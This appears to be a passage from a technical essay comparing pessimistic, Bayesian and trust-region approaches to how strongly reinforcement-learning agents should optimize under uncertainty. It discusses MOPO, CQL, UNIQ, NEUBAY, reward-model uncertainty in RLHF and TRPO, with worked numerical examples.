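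Pessimism doesn't supply missing knowledge, though. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the coefficient is infinite, no method can consistently improve on existing practice without further assumptions.

In this way, offline reinforcement learning ties optimization strength to confidence through the values it assigns to actions. The search for the highest penalized value is unrestricted, but the penalty shrinks as records accumulate, so the learner departs further from recorded practice where it has more evidence. If treatment B had cured 90% of 1,000 patients, the lower end of its estimated cure rate would be 86%, and the same learner would switch to it. Under the same rule, its optimization strength, measured from the reference policy, would then be higher.

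### What the theory leaves open

Pessimists still have to decide which quantity to evaluate in the worst case. Suppose treatment C cures between 50% and 60% of patients, and treatment D between 40% and 90%. A doctor who maximizes the worst-case cure rate picks C. A doctor who minimizes the worst-case regret, the loss compared with the best available choice, picks D, because D can be at most 20 points worse than C, while C can be 40 points worse than D. Jiang and Xie also describe a rule that maximizes the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. The resulting policy is never worse than the reference policy, provided the true model is among those the learner still considers plausible, so the rule would suit a hospital whose current practice is tolerable.

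The guarantees are also harder to apply when the learner uses neural networks. With a linear model, a learner can calculate an uncertainty range for every state and action. Programmers often apply the linear formula to a network's last layer, but Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee. Another common method penalizes the new policy for departing from the recorded one, using the logarithm of how much likelier it makes each action. They consider this a weak restraint. An action can become 22,000 times as likely and add only 10 to the logarithm. Limits on KL divergence, which averages these logarithms, have the same weakness.

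### MOPO, MOReL and conservative Q-learning

Three methods from 2020 turned the principle into working programs. Two of them, MOPO and MOReL, learn a world model from the records and train a policy inside it. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted a learner that could leave the recorded behaviour when the likely gain was worth the risk, because the records may contain only mediocre behaviour or come from a different task. They change the reward for each imagined step:

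penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error at that step, and λ sets how much the error counts. The proof starts from the fact that the difference between a policy's return in the model and in reality equals γ times a sum over the imagined steps. Each term in the sum is the average value of the next state according to the model, minus its average value in reality. If u is never smaller than the distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states, a large enough λ makes the penalty at each step at least as large as the corresponding term. The penalized return in the model is then a lower bound on the real return. A policy that maximizes this bound falls short of any other policy's real return by at most twice the total penalty that the other policy would incur in the model.

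The λ in this proof can be very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the simplest version of the proof needs λ = 99, so a distance of 0.01 nearly cancels the largest possible reward for that step. In practice, nobody has an error estimate with the guarantee the proof requires. Yu and colleagues used the learned model's predicted variance, which may include some aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes methods of this type as typically using ensemble disagreement, so that the penalty reflects only epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies such a penalty to real robots, with a λ that the designer chooses.

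MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a hard threshold instead of a gradual penalty. When the models in its ensemble disagree too much about a step, the simulated run ends there with a large loss. Suppose a reward of 10 lies beyond three doubtful steps, and MOPO's penalty is 2 for each. MOPO's learner still expects a total of 4, so it goes ahead. If disagreement on those steps exceeds MOReL's threshold, MOReL's run ends before reaching the reward. Yu and colleagues saw a potential advantage in their softer penalty, since it lets a policy take a few risks and return to familiar states. The hard threshold is safer if the error estimates are unreliable, because no predicted reward can outweigh it.

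A later comparison, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is relevant to whether to limit the search or penalize the values. Designers had usually kept imagined runs short to limit the build-up of errors, but much longer runs with larger penalties typically did better. The penalties also tracked the model's actual errors more closely than they tracked distance from the data, and successful penalties could be small even far from any record. This is desirable if the model is accurate there, but it depends on the ensemble detecting its own errors, which becomes harder when a strong search exploits the errors it missed.

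Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, needs no world model. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes down the Q-values of actions the learner's policy prefers and pushes up those of recorded actions. A coefficient α sets the strength of both. Ignoring effects from later steps, this lowers the value of a policy π in a state by

α × Σ π(a) × (π(a)/b(a) − 1)

where b(a) is how often the recorded policy took action a in that state. A learner that copies the recorded policy pays nothing. If it always takes an action that the recorded policy took half the time, it pays α. For an action taken 10% of the time it pays 9α, and for one taken 1% of the time it pays 99α.

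With a large enough α, the estimated value of the learner's policy is a lower bound on its true value. Kumar and colleagues report that the method often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially on complex mixtures of data. But the penalty depends on how rare an action is in the data, not on how uncertain its value is. In a million records, an action taken 1% of the time occurs ten thousand times. The estimate of its value may be very precise, but the penalty still includes a factor of 99.

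More data reduces the α that the proof requires, but the same α applies to every state, so it has to be large enough for the state with the fewest records. For the same departure from recorded behaviour, a state with 100 records needs an α a hundred times as large as one with a million records. Setting α for the first state makes the learner far too cautious in the second.

Experiments in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) may show this drawback. CQL was trained on mixtures of random and expert records, and its performance on two simulated robots fell as the random share grew. A larger random share makes the expert's actions rarer, so CQL penalizes a policy more for choosing them. But the smaller share of expert records may explain part of the fall by itself.

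### Letting the caution vary from state to state

In theory, the penalty for an action should be inversely proportional to the square root of its number of records, so an action with 100 records in a given state would get ten times the penalty of one with 10,000. MOPO's penalty already varies roughly this way because it depends on the model's uncertainty. The corresponding settings in CQL and in another popular method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), are the same for every state and action.

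IQL, by Kostrikov and colleagues, estimates the value of a state as an expectile of the Q-values of the actions recorded there, so it never evaluates an action outside the records. An expectile is like an average, but it gives weight τ to squared errors above it and 1 − τ to those below, so it equals the average when τ = 0.5. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the expectile is exactly τ, so τ = 0.9 gives the state a value of 0.9, close to that of its best recorded actions. In effect, τ sets how strongly the learner selects among the recorded actions. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) makes τ depend on how certain the value of each state is, which ties optimization strength very directly to confidence.

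UNIQ sets aside 20% of the records for calibration and trains value networks on the rest, with an ensemble of three at each of the expectile levels 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It estimates epistemic uncertainty as σ(s), the standard deviation among the three networks' values at the 0.7 level. The gap between the average values at 0.9 and 0.5 reflects how widely returns vary by chance, and UNIQ uses it only as a diagnostic.

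A disagreement of 0.5 might be large on one task and trivial on another, so UNIQ rescales it by conformal calibration. For each held-out step, it measures the error between the value of the current state and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. It sets a threshold q̂ so that about 90% of these errors fall below it. UNIQ then divides the disagreement by q̂ to get u(s) = σ(s)/q̂, and recalculates q̂ every 5,000 training steps.

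The last step converts u into an expectile:

τ(s) = 0.5 + 0.4 × sigmoid(−5 × (u(s) − 1))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. The learner uses τ = 0.89 at u = 0.2, 0.7 at u = 1, and 0.51 at u = 1.8. The last is nearly a plain average of the recorded actions. On two of the nine tasks, the upper limit is 0.95 instead of 0.9. UNIQ also subtracts κ × σ(s), with a fixed weight κ, from the state values that it uses to train the Q-function.

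Upadhyay tested UNIQ on D4RL, a standard collection of offline data, using nine tasks in which simulated robots run, hop or walk. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. UNIQ averaged 85.2 and IQL averaged 81.6. UNIQ scored higher on all nine tasks, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. The IQL scores come from published reports, while the UNIQ scores are averages of only three training runs per task.

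EDAC, which trains a much larger ensemble of Q-functions, averaged 92.9. Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times as much memory as UNIQ. Like related methods, EDAC uses the lowest value in the ensemble. This biases value estimates downward, the reverse of the optimizer's curse, and lowers them most where the ensemble disagrees most, so EDAC's lead is not evidence for a fixed penalty. It suggests that a larger and more varied ensemble may matter more than conformal rescaling.

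The ablations, in which Upadhyay removed or changed one part of UNIQ at a time, are less favourable than the main results. They cover four tasks with one training run each.

| Version | Weight κ | Average of four tasks | Hopping robot, replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Chosen per task | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Full method | 0 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Full method | 1 | 48.0 | 13.7 |
| Same τ in every state | 1 | 49.1 | 31.5 |
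| No conformal rescaling | 1 | 45.2 | 16.1 |
| One network per level | No effect | 59.1 | 57.1 |

Replay data are the records another learner produced during its own training. On this task, the full method scored 59.3 and the version without rescaling scored 16.1, but the two runs used different values of κ, and at κ = 1 the full method does just as badly. The comparison therefore doesn't support Upadhyay's conclusion that rescaling is critical here. Averaged over the four tasks at κ = 1, rescaling raises the score by about 3 points and varying τ lowers it by about 1. Both effects are far smaller than the effect of κ, and single runs are weak evidence for differences of that size.

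The last row gives the most reason to doubt that the coupling helps. With one network per level there is no disagreement, so τ stays at its maximum in every state and the κ penalty disappears. This version can't respond to uncertainty, yet its average is within 0.3 points of the full method's. Upadhyay calls the result an artefact of the settings and the small set of tasks, which is possible. UNIQ may well improve on IQL, but these ablations don't establish that adapting to uncertainty is the reason.

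Upadhyay also had to choose κ for each task, a choice UNIQ was meant to make unnecessary. He set it to 0 for two tasks and 0.5 for the other seven, and names learning it automatically as the next step. The conformal guarantee is that at least 90% of new prediction errors will fall below q̂, if they come from the same source as the calibration records. It doesn't apply to any particular state, and UNIQ uses q̂ to rescale a different quantity, the disagreement, by the same factor everywhere. The learner's new policy may also visit states that the records rarely contain.

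Dividing by q̂ also makes UNIQ least cautious early in training, when its networks are at their worst. If the networks predict badly, the threshold q̂ is large, and the same disagreement counts for less. With a disagreement of 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives τ = 0.7, but a threshold of 2.5 gives τ = 0.89. Upadhyay reports that the threshold takes about 300,000 of the million training steps to settle. A learner can use a measure like this to judge which states are more doubtful than others, but not to detect that its whole model is poor.

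Zhang and colleagues compute a penalty from only two Q-functions, which many methods already train. Their lower bound is the average of the two values minus half the difference between them, which equals the smaller value. The learner shifts its preferred action slightly in the direction that raises this bound, then uses the shifted action in its training targets. Zhang and colleagues reduce the shift to zero by the end of training, reasoning that a better policy needs less pessimism. The level of caution therefore follows a schedule, which will match the learner's real uncertainty only if training goes as planned.

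### The same penalty for reward models

When developers train a language model with a reward model, the next state is never in doubt, because adding a word to a text has a known result. The uncertainty is in the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what single number should replace an uncertain reward. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

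reference probability × exp(reward/β)

A small β therefore allows strong optimization, and a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

Suppose the reward model gives a distribution p over the possible rewards r of an answer. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

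effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

To solve this, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of KL divergence shows that the expression in brackets equals

β × KL(Q, Q*) − β × log Z

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary does best by choosing Q*. The effective reward is −β log Z. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then log Z is −μ/β + σ²/(2β²), which gives

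effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

Developers who use several reward models already had three rules for combining their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases. As β grows, the penalty for moving becomes too large for the adversary to move, and the effective reward approaches the average. As β approaches zero, the penalty almost disappears and the effective reward falls to the lowest score. For a normal distribution, subtracting 1/(2β) times the variance from the average gives the exact answer.

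The value of β can change which of two answers looks better. Suppose a safe answer has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and an uncertain answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| β | Safe answer | Uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | −3.50 |

The safe answer overtakes the uncertain one in effective reward when β falls below 0.96. At β = 0.5, training on the average reward would multiply the odds of the uncertain answer over the safe one by 2.7 compared with the reference model, while training on the effective reward divides them by 2.5. Caution increases with optimization pressure because a smaller β both lets the model move further from its reference and gives the adversary more freedom.

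But that link is an assumption. The β in training controls how far the language model may move, and the adversary's β controls how much the developers distrust the reward model. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and say that they need not be. If the adversary's β were four times the training β, the two answers would change places at a training β of 0.24. The formula removes a free setting only for developers who set the two equal. The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that equal values work better than a multiple chosen by trial and error.

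The normal approximation also fails at small β. In an example based on the paper's illustration, eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it −1, so the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 2, the exact effective reward is 0.41 and the approximation gives 0.44. At β = 0.1, the exact reward is −0.84, but the approximation gives −2.6, far below the lowest score from any model. This error is most likely to matter under strong optimization, when developers most need the penalty.

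The estimate of σ² may also be poor. With five reward models, its typical relative error is about 71% even if their scores are independent and normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues add that the variance is useful only if it reflects real epistemic uncertainty. The usual training method makes that harder to achieve because it gives 51% and 99% preferences for an answer the same label. They suggest keeping the original percentages and training with a measure such as the Brier score. Reward models can also make the same mistake, in which case their scores agree and the penalty is small.

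The same paper also contains a derivation in which uncertainty raises an answer's value by exactly as much as it lowered it before. If exp(r/β) is the probability that an answer with reward r counts as optimal, then averaging this probability over the possible rewards and applying Bayes' rule gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β) when the reward is normally distributed. The earlier minus sign therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty about the reward alone. Pessimists can defend the assumption by pointing out that optimization acts much like an adversary, since it selects the answers that the reward model overrates.

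## The view that an agent should maximize expected value and add no extra caution

Bayesians handle overrated options differently, by correcting the ratings and then choosing the highest. Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 70% chance of earning 10 and a 30% chance of earning nothing. The plan's expected value is 7, which is already 3 below the possible 10 because of the agent's doubt. Subtracting another 2 because the outcome is uncertain would count the same doubt twice. The agent would then choose a certain 6 over the plan and, over many such choices, earn less.

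On this view, an agent should treat a 30% probability the same way whether it comes from a dice roll or from ignorance. Decision theorists call this ambiguity neutrality. If a loss of 10 does more harm than a gain of 10 does good, the agent should reflect that in the value it gives each outcome rather than add a separate penalty for ignorance.

### Correcting the estimates

The argument only works if the probabilities are good, and raw estimates are not good enough because of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the options' true values. It updates the prior on the estimates and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If true values and errors are both normally distributed,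 the formula is:

corrected estimate = prior mean + s²/(s² + e²) × (raw estimate − prior mean)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The correction removes most of a rough estimate's lead over the average, but much less of a precise one's. The table uses a prior mean of 0 and s = 1. Its last column gives a pessimistic value by subtracting one standard deviation of the uncertainty that remains after the correction.

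| Option | Raw estimate | Error (e) | Corrected estimate | After a further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.29 |
| C | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.99 |

The correction moves B from second place to last. The further penalty then puts A ahead of C, although C is worth 0.1 more on average.

If an agent uses a correct prior to correct its value estimates, the optimizer's curse disappears. Each corrected estimate is the average true value of all options that would look the same to the agent. Picking the option with the highest corrected estimate uses no information that the correction left out, so that estimate is still right on average for the chosen option. The agent can compare a million options instead of a hundred without expecting disappointment, and has no reason to limit its search.

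The optimizer's curse returns when the agent's prior is wrong. Suppose s and e are both 1, as in the earlier 100-option example, but the agent believes s is 2. It then keeps 80% of each estimate's lead instead of 50%, so it expects the winner to be 2.8 better than average and gets about 1.8. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also notes that too wide a prior leaves part of the bias in place. A wrong prior can also make the agent choose a worse option. If it believed s was 3, it would rank B above A in the table, although A is worth 1 more.

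According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), Bayesian analysis is arguably most sensitive to the prior when the best results have been selected from many experiments. The paper proposes a separate adjustment for each experiment to reduce that sensitivity. An agent can also estimate s from the spread of its own estimates. But most of those estimates are for ordinary options, and a hard search depends on how values and errors behave at the extremes.

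The correction also changes the choice between the two treatments in the previous section, where 700 of 1,000 patients recovered with A and 9 of 10 with B. Suppose a doctor's experience with similar treatments counts as much as data from 20 earlier patients, of whom 12 recovered. Adding these to each record gives an estimated recovery rate of 69.8% for A and 70.0% for B. The pessimist firmly preferred A, but this doctor is almost indifferent about the next patient. If many more patients are coming, the doctor has a reason to try B, because ten more results could change its estimate a lot but would hardly change A's.

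### When the agent doesn't know which world it is in

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this reasoning with the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, as in a card game with hidden hands. In an epistemic POMDP, the agent doesn't know which world it is in. It has a set of candidate worlds that fit its data, each with a probability. At the start of each episode, one of these worlds is drawn at random and then stays fixed, and the agent has to work out from its observations which one it is in. If the prior behind these probabilities is right, a policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward in the real world.

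Ghosh and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. In a familiar zoo, the robot would do better to walk straight to the otters. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking is better. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are not the best in any of the candidate worlds. An agent that plans only for the world it considers most probable would never take those actions.

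*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach to argue against pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. In its example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked, and a picture indicates which one. Suppose the picture is unfamiliar, and the agent gives the first door a 70% chance of being unlocked and each of the others 10%. A policy that depends only on the current state tries the first door, and if that is locked, it tries the same door forever. Pessimism doesn't help, because the policy still can't learn from its failure. A policy with memory tries the doors in turn and always gets out, after 1.6 attempts on average.

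The paper's other example is a driver whose records cover the main road well and a side street poorly. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street has a 60% chance of being clear, and takes 20 minutes if it is and 90 if it isn't. A driver who has to commit in advance should take the main road, because the side street takes 48 minutes on average. But a driver who can discover the obstruction after 5 minutes and turn back loses only 10 minutes when the street is blocked, which lowers the average for trying the side street first to 28 minutes. The side street becomes the better choice because the driver can reverse the decision, even though the driver's model is no better.

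Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy without memory, however pessimistic, can fall far short of the best adaptive one. But finding the best adaptive policy exactly would require a probability for every world that fits the agent's data, which is infeasible for most real tasks. Their algorithm approximates this calculation with an ensemble of value functions.

### NEUBAY

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tests the Bayesian view on standard offline tasks with an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". The paper starts with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. The known arm pays out half the time. The records contain no pulls of the other arm, so the ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for that arm. With a large enough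 uncertainty penalty, the agent pulls the known arm on all 100 turns, whatever the other arm pays. Without the penalty, it tries the unknown arm for a while and then settles on the better one. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the unknown arm is worse and much more if it is better.

For example, suppose every payout rate for the unknown arm is equally likely. The agent pulls it ten times and keeps pulling it only if it paid out at least six times. The expected total is 60.2, against 50 for an agent that never tries the arm. Trying it lowers the expected total by 5 if the arm never pays and raises it by about 40 if the arm pays 90% of the time.

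For harder tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 world models on the records and treats them as equally probable candidate worlds. It draws one model for the whole of each imagined run, without telling the agent which. The agent remembers the run so far and learns to maximize its expected reward, with no penalty for uncertainty. To do well, it has to learn to recognize which kind of world it is in.

Removing the penalty brings back the overestimated Q-values of offline learning. NEUBAY deals with them by imagining very long runs. After H imagined steps, the training target is

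discounted sum of the H imagined rewards + γ^H × Q(state reached, next action)

and the errors in Q enter through the last term. With γ = 0.99, that term has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A long run therefore depends much less on Q, but more on the world model, whose errors accumulate. Ni and colleagues limit these errors with layer normalization, a rescaling inside the network that caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions on one task ran out of control after about ten steps.

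They also stop a run when the models disagree more than on any of the recorded data. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the upper quartile of run lengths was between 64 and 512 steps.

NEUBAY had the best average score so far on 7 of 33 datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on 3 of them. But on each of the four groups of tasks, a conservative method had a higher average. On the simulated robots of D4RL, NEUBAY scored 80.1 and the best competing method scored 83.6. On a set of mazes, it scored 28.8 and the best competing model-based method scored 64.9.

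NEUBAY's results depended on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, 5 of 7 datasets of fairly good behaviour with moderate variety, and only 3 of 15 datasets of fairly good behaviour that covered a narrow range. Ni and colleagues suggest that their ensemble may represent uncertainty badly on the narrow datasets. A pessimistic method that stays close to the recorded behaviour also loses little when that behaviour is already good.

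They then changed parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. The last two groups in this table leave out tasks with a score of zero.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Small penalty (0.2) | Large penalty (5) | No memory | Runs stop sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 | 16.7 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 1.9 |
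| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 32.7 |

A large penalty lowers performance in every group, which supports the Bayesian view, and a small one makes almost no difference on the D4RL robots. But some individual tasks need the penalty. On one dataset for the hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also chose the other settings to suit the version without a penalty, which gives that version an advantage.

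The results in the column without memory fit the theory less well. A Bayesian agent is supposed to gain by learning which world it is in, but on the NeoRL robots NEUBAY did slightly better without memory. Memory may matter little there because the robots are tested in the same world that produced the data. The long imagined runs seem to explain more of NEUBAY's success than adaptation does, except in the mazes. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by trying policies in the real environment. This is common in the field, but a hospital that can't experiment on patients couldn't do it.

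### A limit on horizon returns

NEUBAY doesn't penalize uncertainty, but it does use uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulated run. The agent plans hundreds of steps ahead where its models agree and only a short way where they don't. Its optimization strength, measured by its planning horizon, therefore scales with its confidence. MOReL ends an uncertain run with a large penalty, whereas NEUBAY uses Q to estimate the rewards that would have followed, so the agent has no special reason to avoid that region.

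Earlier methods limited imagined runs much more tightly. MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) starts short runs from states the agent has really visited and lengthens them on a fixed schedule during training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) criticizes such schedules for treating the model as equally accurate everywhere. Its algorithm, MACURA, ends each run when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold, or after ten steps. MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots tested.

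The ten-step maximum has a theoretical basis. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that a policy's real return is at least its return in the model minus a term for accumulated error. Suppose the predicted distribution of next states is off by at most 1% at every step and no reward exceeds 1. Ignoring discounting, the error term for a 10-step run is 1.1, and the total reward is at most 10. For a 100-step run, the error term is 101, which exceeds the largest possible total reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. NEUBAY's runs are often longer than 100 steps, so the support for them is experimental.

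Those experiments also show that stopping sooner isn't always more cautious. It only helps if the agent has something more reliable than the model to fall back on. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of recorded steps, the score fell almost to zero on 16 datasets because the agent had to rely on overestimated Q-values. In MACURA, a high threshold let the agent exploit errors in the model, but a low one also made training unstable, probably because the imagined data became too narrow.

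### When a trial can't be undone

The unknown arm in the bandit was safe to try. Suppose instead that the first pull might break the machine for good, ending all further rewards. The agent can also give up 2 units of reward for an inspection that reveals whether the pull would break the machine. If the arm is safe, the agent follows the ten-pull strategy.

| Chance that the first pull is fatal | Never try | Try at once | Inspect first |
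|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| 10% | 50 | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| 30% | 50 | 42.1 | 55.1 |

If the agent can't inspect the machine, it maximizes expected value by trying the arm when the chance of disaster is below about 17%. With a very long future, the limit rises only to 20%, because the possible loss grows along with the possible gain. If a fatal pull also did a million units of harm to other people, the limit would fall to about one in 100,000. An agent that maximizes expected value can therefore be extremely cautious without a penalty for uncertainty, because the calculation already includes the size of the loss.

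But the answer depends on a probability that the agent can't estimate from the records, because they contain no pulls of this arm. Suppose the agent puts the chance of the million-unit disaster at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand. It pulls the arm because it expects to gain about 10 and lose 1, but the true expected loss is 1,000. In the original bandit, an agent with a bad prior loses a few rewards before it corrects itself, but here it may never get the chance. The best argument for pessimism is that it protects against errors in the probabilities themselves.

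NEUBAY's tests don't cover this problem, because the algorithm starts with the rule for when an episode ends, such as when a robot falls over. Ni and colleagues accept that designers may want to restore the penalty where safety is critical. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) offers a compromise, in which the agent explores but switches back to a known safe policy before it reaches a state it can't recover from. That works only if the agent can tell in time that it is approaching such a state.

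### From pessimism to optimism

When agents can try actions and learn from their mistakes, researchers often recommend optimism. The standard rule for this setting, called online learning, is to choose the option whose plausible range of values has the highest upper end. In the example of the two treatments, the doctor would choose B. If B turns out worse than hoped, the new results lower its estimate and the doctor returns to A. A pessimist who never tries B would never find out if B was better. This optimism is a simpler substitute for the full Bayesian calculation of what a trial is worth.

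The right choice depends on how many decisions remain. Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. One is known to pay out 60% of the time, and the other is equally likely to have any payout rate. With one pull left, the agent should play the known machine, because the unknown one has only a 50% chance of paying out. With 100 pulls left, trying the unknown machine ten times and then playing whichever machine has the higher expected rate raises the expected number of payouts from 60 to about 65. The agent starts with the same confidence in both cases, so a rule based on confidence alone would get one of them wrong.

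*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) studies the shift from pessimism to optimism in agents that start with recorded data and then act. Pessimism tends to suit short horizons and optimism long ones, but when optimism becomes the better choice depends on the problem. The paper's algorithm stays competitive with both. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the idea to options with shared features, so a result for one option is also informative about others. The more its agent has played pessimistically, the more it can explore. With high probability, it performs close to both the optimistic and the pessimistic solution.

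An agent may also be able to wait until it is acting to choose how cautious to be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies that give different weights to predicted reward and to certainty about the model. In its experiments, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the physics and the rewards. While the agent acts, a second algorithm chooses one of the policies at each step and trains it further. On average, this did better than the rival methods on both kinds of task.

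The case for dropping pessimism is therefore strongest for agents that keep learning. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should prepare such agents to explore whenever an action's expected benefit, including what the agent would learn from it, exceeds its expected loss. If training leaves an untried action with almost no chance of being chosen, the agent may never learn to use it later. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and list overestimation as a major unsolved problem once the penalties are removed. They also note that current benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves as it interacts with the world, so the main advantage Bayesians claim has had little testing outside bandits and other simple tasks.

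## The view that tested results should set the limit

Bayesians and pessimists both rely on the agent's own estimate of what it doesn't know, so a bad estimate misleads both. Others would ignore the agent's confidence and set the limit by how accurate its predictions have been. An agent that kept being wrong would have to search less even if it reported 99% confidence, but it could search harder after a run of correct predictions, whatever confidence it reported.

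### The ratio test

This idea is decades old in numerical optimization, which looks for the input that gives a function its lowest value. The optimizer builds a simple model of the function around its current point, usually a quadratic one. The model is accurate nearby and gets worse with distance, so the optimizer relies on it only within a certain radius. This area is the trust region. The optimizer moves to the point in the region that the model rates best, and then calculates:

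ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

*Trust-Region Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimization, gives a standard rule for adjusting the radius, which limits how far each step can go. The rule uses the ratio of the actual improvement from a step to the improvement the model predicted. If the ratio is below 1/4, the optimizer cuts the radius to a quarter of its current length. If the ratio is above 3/4 and the step went as far as the radius allowed, it doubles the radius, up to a maximum. Otherwise the radius stays the same. The optimizer also undoes any step that made things worse.

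For example, a baker adjusts an oven's temperature to spoil less bread. The region starts with a radius of 8 degrees, and each step in this example goes to its edge.

| Step | Radius | Predicted reduction | Actual reduction | Ratio | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8° | 10 kg | 9 kg | 0.9 | Keep the change and double the radius to 16° |
| 2 | 16° | 12 kg | −3 kg | −0.25 | Undo the change and cut the radius to 4° |
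| 3 | 4° | 4 kg | 2 kg | 0.5 | Keep the change and leave the radius at 4° |

The rule doesn't use the model's confidence, but its limit can still stop having any effect. According to Chen (2025), in lecture notes also titled *Trust-Region Methods*, this happens if the model uses the function's exact second derivatives and the search closes in on a well-behaved minimum. The optimizer's steps eventually all fall inside the region, so the radius no longer affects them.

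*A consistently adaptive trust-region method* (2024) points out that the test makes the search very slow on some functions, with the number of steps growing with the square of the required accuracy. To fix this, the paper adds to the predicted improvement a term that grows with the slope at the new point, so a step that ends on a steep slope needs a larger actual improvement to pass.

A more serious problem for agents is that they can test a step only after taking it. The baker loses 3 kg of bread at step 2 and turns the oven back down, but an agent that has deleted a hospital's records can't undo the deletion.

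### TRPO and PPO keep the region and drop the test

Schulman, Levine and colleagues brought trust regions to modern reinforcement learning in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO. The learner gathers experience with its current policy and uses it to predict how well a slightly different policy would do. The prediction takes account of how much likelier the new policy makes each action, but not of the different situations that the new policy will lead to. It therefore gets worse as the new policy moves away from the old one, much like the baker's quadratic model. The theory behind TRPO gives a lower bound:

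real performance ≥ predicted performance − C × largest KL divergence between the two policies

A learner that maximized the right-hand side at every update would never get worse. To allow larger steps, TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence and averages the divergence over situations instead of taking the largest value. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) describes δ as a hyperparameter, a setting the designer chooses. With δ = 0.01, a standard inequality implies that an update shifts at most about 7% of the policy's probability between actions, on average across situations. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the worst possible loss from one update depends on δ. That is a reason to keep δ small, but it doesn't show whether the learner's predictions have been accurate.

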